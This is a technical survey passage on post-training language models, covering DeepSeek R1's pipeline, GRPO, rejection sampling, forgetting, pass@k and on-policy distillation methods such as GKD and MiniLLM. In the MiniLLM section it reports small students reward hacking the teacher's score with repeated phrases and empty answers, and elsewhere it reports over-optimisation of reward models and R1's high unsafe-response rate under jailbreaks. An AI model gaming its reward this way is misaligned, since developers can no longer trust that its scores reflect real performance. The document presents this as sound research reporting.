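Training strongly reinforces a correct answer that is rare in its group, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. The starting model therefore matters a lot when there are no demonstrations. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. At the start of training, the model was correct in 15.6% of its attempts at problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high school students. If it solves a given problem at that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer, compared with 1.6% if it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts.

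GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed R1-Zero's drift without keeping it close to the base model. DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less memory, computation and tuning. PPO's value model is also hard to train for long reasoning, because the language model may later retract what it has written.

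### What R1-Zero learned and what it lacked

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. (Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give an earlier figure of 71.0%.) Its answers grew much longer, and words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common after step 8,000, which DeepSeek presents as a sign that the model had discovered a new way of reasoning. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped, so that change may partly explain the timing.

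R1-Zero was given no demonstrations in post-training, but its pretraining data probably included many worked solutions. DeepSeek says the data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages held a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether reinforcement learning had only brought out reasoning learned from another model, DeepSeek repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from copying earlier reasoning models, but they may still have depended heavily on ordinary worked solutions in the pretraining data.

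DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. After the reasoning, it gave only the final result, without an explanation. Training only on checkable problems had apparently made it worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for the base model and 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after conventional SFT and reinforcement learning.

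### R1: the two phases, twice

R1's training runs through SFT and reinforcement learning and then repeats both.

1. DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model learned from these by SFT. DeepSeek describes the motive as mainly to make a better product.
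2. Reinforcement learning followed, with verifiable rewards and an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. The model from step 2 wrote new answers, DeepSeek selected the best, and the base model learned from them by SFT, together with examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

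DeepSeek tested the model after each step:

| Test (%) | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval, instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
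| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The demonstrations alone raised the IF-Eval score 25 points above R1-Zero's, but they did not improve performance in mathematics. After the first full pass through both phases, the model was ahead of R1-Zero on programming but still behind on AIME, CNMO and GPQA. The finished R1 caught up on AIME but not on CNMO or GPQA.

The comparison does not establish that demonstrations harm mathematics. The language reward may have lowered R1's scores, although in a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model it left mathematics scores about the same and only slightly lowered coding scores. R1 also had less training, since its whole pipeline, excluding the creation of the SFT data, took 41,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. The comparison does show that a strong base model can learn to solve checkable problems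 without a first phase, though a first phase made readable, obedient answers much easier to get.

No program can check whether an essay is good, so in step 4 DeepSeek used the learned reward models it had avoided earlier. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, so this part is RLAIF. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. When it trained against the helpfulness model for longer, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The harmlessness model scores the chain of thought as well as the answer, whereas OpenAI avoided scoring the chain of thought in deliberative alignment.

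The safety training was not very robust. In DeepSeek's own tests, without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the plain questions and 85.9% of the same questions with a jailbreak added. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 17.6% and 36.4%.

### Sample, keep the best, fine-tune

For step 3, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from the step 2 model and kept only the correct ones. It also threw out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects. SFT then started again from the base model, so the first round of reinforcement learning shaped R1 only through the text that the step 2 model had produced.

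The technique is called rejection sampling, or expert iteration when developers repeat it, and it has several well-known relatives:

- STaR (2022) has a model write out its reasoning and fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the right answer. For problems it gets wrong, the model sees the answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
- ReST (2023) alternates between sampling a large batch and fine-tuning on the part of it that scores above a threshold, which rises as training goes on.
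- RAFT (2023) fine-tunes on the samples that a reward model ranks highest.
- Llama 2's chat version (2023) used the same kind of selection for several rounds of RLHF, and Meta added PPO only in the last of them.

In the group of four with two correct answers, GRPO gives the answers weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rejection sampling gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it never pushes a wrong answer down. On fresh samples, rejection sampling is the basic policy gradient without a baseline, and its updates point in the same direction as GRPO's on average. In practice, a policy gradient keeps sampling from the changing model, whereas DeepSeek trained for two or three passes over a fixed collection. A fixed collection makes training easier to run and lets people inspect and clean the data beforehand, but the model gets no feedback on mistakes it starts making during those passes.

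Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all the distributions that are always correct, rejection sampling produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3, another correct solution 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers raises the probabilities of the correct solutions to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a divergence of 0.92. A model that always wrote the second solution would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be 2.30.

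### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's other skills less than SFT does. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, improved performance on the new task and left the old skills nearly unchanged. Under SFT, the model reached similar scores on the new task only by losing a substantial part of its old skills, most of all in mathematics.

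The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the forward KL divergence on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% in the language models. SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when it used the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself, which is encouraging for DeepSeek's step 3.

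They then tested whether the old skills were protected by training on the model's own text or by giving wrong answers negative weight. One method trained on the model's own fresh samples but ignored the wrong ones, which is rejection sampling with constant resampling. It behaved like GRPO. Another used both right and wrong answers from other sources, and it behaved like SFT. In these tests, training on the model's own text protected the old skills, and the negative weights made little difference. Lai and colleagues had argued the opposite earlier in 2025.

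However, on-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its existing abilities. PPO damaged InstructGPT's reading comprehension, and R1-Zero followed instructions less well than its base model did. Both results are compatible with the idea that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting point, since a long run on its own text can still move it far. The proof that policy gradients find the nearest solution also assumes a convex set of possible policies, which a neural network's policies don't form. And in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the text did. Shenfeld and colleagues' result is convincing for moderate-sized models learning one task, but they leave open whether it holds for the largest models.

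### Generalisation

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still do a task after the rules change. They briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then trained that checkpoint further with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Other tests changed only the visual input.

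| Change between training and test | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, surroundings as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, surroundings as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

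Reinforcement learning improved performance in all six tests, while SFT reduced it. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to reflect the model still answering "northeast" when the only valid answers are left and right, more than a loss of spatial reasoning. The SFT data only ever showed one rule, so training gave the model no incentive to use the instructions that stated it.

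The reinforcement learning also had the advantage that the model could try each problem several times, with comments from a verifier between attempts. In the card game, with the same total computation, ten rounds of verification improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points, while one round improved it by 0.48. At least in that game, much of the generalisation seems to come from practice at correcting errors.

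Better data may help SFT as well. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to make SFT generalise as well as reinforcement learning in vision-language models by filtering the training examples. It also cites earlier evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found the same at 32 billion parameters, where a Qwen model fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples from step 3 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. So "SFT memorises" describes what happens with narrow demonstrations, but it is too strong as a general rule.

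### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it became more reliable at problems it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, then

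$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 128 attempts succeeds, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

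Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. The base model correctly answered 25 of the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was properly reasoned.

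The finding fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which favours answers that were already fairly likely. It also fits the arithmetic of GRPO, which gives no learning signal on a problem until one of the samples succeeds. Yue and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve, because the new reasoning came from outside the model.

Yue and colleagues' evidence is strong for the models they tested, but it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. "Solvable in principle" is a generous standard, and being right on the first attempt is a real gain for anyone who can't check 128 answers. The experiments used relatively small models and the training recipes of early 2025. Yue and colleagues themselves limit the conclusion to current methods, and suggest longer training, better exploration and multi-turn interaction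 as ways to improve on them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which arranges the problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones. Zhao and colleagues take a middle view, that reinforcement learning mostly reshapes behaviour the model can already produce, but stronger guidance can bring in reasoning that was previously too improbable to sample.

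### When a better start leads to a worse finish

The SFT model with the highest score may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's results, the model that began reinforcement learning at 59.0% on AIME ended at 74.0%, while the one that began at 15.6% ended at 77.9%. The two runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Suppose one model solves 60% of the training problems every time and never solves the other 40%, while a second model solves each problem on 40% of its attempts. The first has the higher average score, but the answers in each of its groups are all right or all wrong, so it can't learn anything from them under GRPO. Nearly every group of 16 answers from the second model will contain both right and wrong answers, and it could in principle learn to solve every problem. Pass@k captures this variety, which an average score misses.

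When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, all their reinforcement learning runs on the card game failed, because the Llama model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. When they started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under the changed rules, and the model kept applying the rules from training. A first phase of SFT can therefore be necessary for one base model and unnecessary for another, and it can also go on too long.

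### Merging the phases

Some researchers want to merge the two phases. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious way to do this, which is to add the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning objective and train on both at once. On mathematics problems, this earned a lower reward than reinforcement learning alone. SFT followed by reinforcement learning started well, but its lead shrank, and it did not consistently beat reinforcement learning alone.

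Chen and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, adds a small set of extra weights that learns to steer the supervised updates. It also trains a copy of the model with reinforcement learning alone, and adjusts the extra weights so that the jointly trained model earns more reward than the copy. BRIDGE had the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested, from 24.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 49.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and beat the alternatives by more than three points on average. However, the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, whose mathematical answers averaged about 6,100 tokens in DeepSeek's SFT data, while Chen and colleagues capped responses at 4,000 or 6,000. The cap could have lowered the scores of the models that had learned to imitate R1 most closely.

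Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, use a single loss for everything. Like DPO, it starts from the formula for the best policy, which fixes how much more or less probable each answer should be than under the reference model. Written with DPO's implied reward $s_\theta$, the loss is the squared distance from that target:

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(s_\theta(x,y)-r(x,y)+\beta\log\hat Z(x)\Big)^2$$

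DPO eliminates $Z$ by comparing two answers. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate $Z$ from 24 sampled answers per prompt and then keep it fixed. The target for an answer doesn't depend on where it came from, so the model can learn from a mix of demonstrations, fresh samples and old samples, including wrong answers.

On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, this method averaged 44.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for BRIDGE, 42.2% for SFT followed by DAPO (a variant of GRPO), and 41.4% for DAPO alone. Demonstrations therefore gave reinforcement learning a small advantage here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The merged method's lead over SFT followed by DAPO grew to 4.4 points when each model had 32 attempts, which suggests that the merged method preserved more variety.

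These are modest gains on small models, and they have not changed the usual order of training. In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues still described SFT on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the common practice for reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues find that recent systems increasingly combine different kinds of training in explicit stages, as R1 did, and add preference optimisation, replay of earlier samples and late transfer from teacher models.

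## Generalized Knowledge Distillation: a teacher model scores the student's own text

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher, usually so that a small model can do a large one's work at lower cost. DeepSeek used a simple form of distillation when it fine-tuned a Qwen model on the examples from R1's training. That student learned only from finished text, with no feedback on its own answers. Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, adds this feedback. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token serve as the score.

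Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, start from a student that has already gone through SFT and call this "analogous to two-stage RLHF training". A few lines of algebra also turn one version of distillation into the penalised objective of RLHF, so the analogy covers more than the order of the phases. But it has limits, which affect how much of its own text, if any, the student needs to write.

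### What the teacher provides

Before GKD, developers mostly distilled language models in one of two ways. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns them by SFT. In token-level distillation, the student trains on a fixed dataset of text and learns to match the teacher's probability distribution over the next token at every position. A distribution contains more information than a single token. If the teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.3, the student learns that both words would fit.

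Both methods leave exposure bias in place because they don't train the student on text like its own. GKD keeps the token-level target but applies it to text the student generates. Suppose again that a student working on an arithmetic problem writes that 7 × 8 is 54. Given this line, the teacher may assign a high probability to a word that begins a correction. The student then has a target for what to write after its own mistake.

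The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can't be a model that returns only text. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on post-training that the teacher and student must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. He thinks this is partly why the method thrives within a single company's family of models.

### DAgger and compounding errors

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. Exposure bias affects such programs too, because a program that copies a good driver never sees how to get back from the edge of the road.

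Ross and Bagnell had already shown that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, independent errors would add up to one mistake on average, but this bound allows 100, one at every step.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
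2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains on the whole collection. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

The sequence already resembles the two-phase pattern, with demonstrations first and then feedback on the learner's own behaviour. The bound on the extra cost falls to roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the learner visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

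GKD replaces the expert's single action with the teacher's full distribution and trains on fresh samples instead of a growing collection. Lambert calls the link to DAgger "more of an analogy" for language models, because the bound counts right and wrong actions while distillation compares probabilities. The bound also assumes that the expert knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, which may not be true of a language model. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that teachers' predictions become less confident as the student's text grows longer.

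### The algorithm

For a piece of text $y$, GKD measures the average difference between the two models' predictions:

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution over the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the text before it, and $q_t$ is the student's. A mixing fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines where the text comes from:

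$$L_{\text{GKD}}(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[D(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(x,y)\big]$$

At each training step, the student answers a batch of prompts with probability $\lambda$; otherwise, the program takes a batch from the dataset. The teacher then computes its distribution at every position in the text, and the update moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary token-level distillation, and setting it to 1 makes training fully on-policy.

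The divergence $D$ is a separate choice. Agarwal and colleagues tried forward KL, reverse KL and a compromise called the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with a mixture of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_b(P\|Q)=b\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+(1-b)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M),\qquad M=bP+(1-b)Q$$

Training with $b$ near 0 behaves like training on forward KL, and training with $b$ near 1 behaves like training on reverse KL. This divergence is bounded, unlike forward and reverse KL.

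The student's weights affect the on-policy loss in two ways. They determine the student's predictions on a given text, and they also determine which texts it writes. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta D(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

GKD uses only the first term. It treats the sampled text as if it came from a dataset and doesn't pass gradients through the sampling, as in DAgger. The second term has the form of REINFORCE, with the negative divergence as the reward, and is noisy in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues report that leaving this term out makes training stable and efficient. Each update is then much like SFT with soft targets on text the student wrote.

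GKD, like reinforcement learning, needs a student that is already competent, but for a different reason. GRPO needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, while in GKD the teacher provides a target at every token even when the answer is wrong. But the teacher can only predict how a text would continue, and gibberish has no good continuation. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that the student already writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

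### Experiments with T5

The experiments used T5, a family of open models from Google. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All of them had first gone through SFT on the task. The table gives their scores after SFT and before distillation. ROUGE-2 measures the overlap of word pairs with a human-written summary.

| Task | Teacher | 800M student | 250M student | 77M student |
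|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (ROUGE-2) | 22 | 19.6 | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 28 | – | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| School arithmetic (% correct) | 27.9 | 20.5 | 10.2 | 4.6 |

Averaged over student sizes, the gains from on-policy GKD were 2.1 times as large as those from the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic. For example, if the usual methods raised a score from 10 to 12, a gain 2.1 times as large would raise it to 14.2.

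Agarwal and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. On summarisation and translation, training with any amount of the student's own text beat training on the fixed dataset alone. On arithmetic, training only on the student's text beat both the fixed dataset and a mixture, and accuracy generally rose with the student's share once that share passed 25%. Sampling from the student made arithmetic training take 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation.

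The arithmetic result probably overstates the benefit of on-policy text. The fixed dataset held about 5,300 worked solutions, and each run took 40,000 steps with 32 examples per step. A student trained only on that dataset would have repeated each solution about 240 times, while the on-policy student kept generating new ones, so some of the gain could come from the greater variety of training text. The summarisation result is better evidence because its dataset was far larger. A 77-million-parameter student trained on its own summaries of 5% of the articles, without their reference summaries, outperformed students given ordinary distillation on all the articles and reference summaries.

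No divergence was best in every setting. In summarisation, the choice of divergence made little difference when the students always picked their most probable token. When they sampled at random, reverse KL and the version of JSD closest to it gave better summaries with less variety. Forward KL did well on arithmetic. Reverse KL was clearly better for general instruction-following, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because it makes the student concentrate on the main intent of an instruction. On-policy training improved instruction-following accuracy by 2 percentage points on one broad benchmark and 1 point on another.

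A student can also outperform its teacher. In one test, both were 800-million-parameter models, but only the teacher had been fine-tuned on arithmetic. Before distillation, the teacher scored 20.5% and the student 14.4%. Afterward, the student scored higher than the teacher, and it did best when trained on its own text.

Every student and every baseline began with SFT, so these results measure only what the second phase adds, not how well on-policy distillation would work without SFT.

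### Adding a reward to the teacher

A teacher's faults limit what distillation can achieve. Even large summarisation models state things that the article doesn't support, and a student that copies them will do so too. Agarwal and colleagues therefore combined distillation with reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-\alpha)\,r(y)-\alpha\,D(x,y)\big]$$

The reward $r$ came from another model, a classifier that judges whether the article implies the summary, so this is a form of RLAIF. The penalty pulls the policy towards the teacher, rather than keeping it near its own starting point as InstructGPT's did. The student can earn more reward and become more like a better model at the same time. The reward and distillation terms use the same sampled answers, so adding distillation to an existing reinforcement learning run adds little overhead.

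The 250-million-parameter student wrote more factually consistent summaries than its teacher, a model twelve times larger. It also had a higher ROUGE-2 score than a student trained with the same reward but kept close to its own starting point. Raising $\alpha$ improved the ROUGE-2 score but reduced the gain in consistency. The reward was also the measure of consistency, so some of the improvement could be over-optimisation of the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that pulling the student towards a teacher could also reduce the alignment tax, but this experiment covered a single task, so it couldn't test that.

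### MiniLLM: keeping the policy gradient

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, developed on-policy distillation at about the same time and kept the part of the gradient that GKD leaves out. They minimise the reverse KL divergence between whole answers. Apart from a constant that averages out, the gradient to follow is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}{\pi_\theta(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}$$

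In MiniLLM, the weight $R_t$ on each token includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, so the update to an early choice depends on what follows it. Suppose a problem has two standard solutions, and the teacher and student each choose between them equally often, but the student can carry out only one of them well. GKD has nothing to correct on the opening token, because the models agree there. It trains the later steps of the solution the student does badly, which a small student may never master. MiniLLM also makes the student less likely to start that solution.

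This extra reach made training harder, and Gu and colleagues needed three remedies:

- The sum over later tokens is noisy. They therefore separated out the current token's contribution and calculated it exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary.
- Small students found degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave high probability. This is reward hacking, even though the scorer is a complete language model. To suppress it, they sampled each token from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher.
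- The average log-ratio is never positive, so every additional token tends to lower the total, and students learned to give empty answers. Dividing by the number of remaining tokens removed this incentive.

MiniLLM also follows the two-phase pattern. It first trains the student with SFT, then uses PPO-style clipping and the extra pretraining loss from InstructGPT in the second phase. Gu and colleagues describe the whole procedure as similar to RLHF.

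The students had 120 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student learned from a 13-billion-parameter teacher, and GPT-4 graded their answers on three sets of instructions. The scores are percentages of the grade GPT-4 gave reference answers.

| | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
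| SFT on the human answers | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
| Token-level distillation | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |

MiniLLM closed roughly half or slightly less of the remaining gap to the teacher. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the other students and rated them about as good as the teacher's. Agarwal and colleagues argue that GKD is simpler and more stable than MiniLLM because it needs none of the three remedies, and more general because it works with any divergence.

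### Distillation as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The reverse KL that MiniLLM minimises is also the RLHF objective for one particular reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, set out the derivation. Take the penalised objective with $\beta=1$, and let the reward for an answer be the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the reference model:

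$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Writing the penalty as an average over the policy's own answers lets the two terms combine:

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\\&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]\\&=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})\end{aligned}$$

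The reference model cancels, so it can be any model. The formula for the best policy under the penalty gives the same result, since multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r}$ gives exactly $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$.

An answer one token long makes this concrete. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the reference model is the student as it was before training:

| Token | Student at the start | Teacher | Reward | Student's probability × reward |
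|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.25 | −0.88 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the student's average reward is −0.63 and the penalty is zero, so the objective is −0.63, the negative of the reverse KL to the teacher. If the student matches the teacher, the average reward and the penalty both rise to 0.63, and the objective reaches its maximum of 0. Always choosing B, the teacher's most likely token, would give a reward of 1.25 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of −0.36, so the penalty keeps the student from producing only that token.

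This reward has the same form as the implied reward in DPO. If the teacher was trained from the reference model by reinforcement learning, and that training reached its optimum, the log-ratio equals the original reward divided by the original $\beta$, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Distillation then trains the student on the teacher's original reward, spread over the individual tokens. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) uses the same connection between reverse-KL distillation and KL-penalised reinforcement learning to reuse off-policy data.

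### Going beyond the teacher

Ordinary reinforcement learning lets developers choose how much the reward counts against the penalty, whereas distillation fixes the ratio at one to one. Yang and colleagues free it by multiplying the reward by a weight $w$, which plays the role of $1/\beta$ in RLHF. They call the result generalised on-policy distillation, or G-OPD. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w}$$

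In the example with three tokens, the best policy changes with $w$ as follows:

| Weight on the reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 1 (teacher) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

A weight below 1 gives a compromise between the reference model and the teacher. A weight above 1 moves the student past the teacher, in the direction from the reference model to the teacher. If reinforcement learning made the teacher better than the reference model, going a little further might make the student better than the teacher. The choice of reference model affects the result at every weight except 1.

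Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B. They trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming and distilled each copy back into the original model. The figures are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks and three programming benchmarks.

| | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
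| Student, weight 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, weight 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

With a weight of 1, the student almost matched the teacher's accuracy and answer length, as the derivation predicts. With a weight of 1.25, it did slightly better than the teacher. The mathematics teacher's shorter training doesn't explain the difference, because another 100 steps of reinforcement learning only brought the teacher to 46.9%, while the student reached 48.0% after 50 steps of distillation. A weight of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. Yang and colleagues think the student then exploits tokens whose log-ratios are large because of errors in the models, another case of over-optimisation.

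They chose 1.25 after seeing results on these benchmarks, which makes the small gains look somewhat better than they would on new tests. They then kept that weight for a different task, distilling a 30-billion-parameter teacher into smaller students. A 4-billion-parameter student's average mathematics score was 35.1% after SFT on the teacher's answers, 42.6% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.3% with the reward weighted at 1.25. The teacher scored 59.7%, so going past the teacher in the formula doesn't mean a much smaller student will outperform it.

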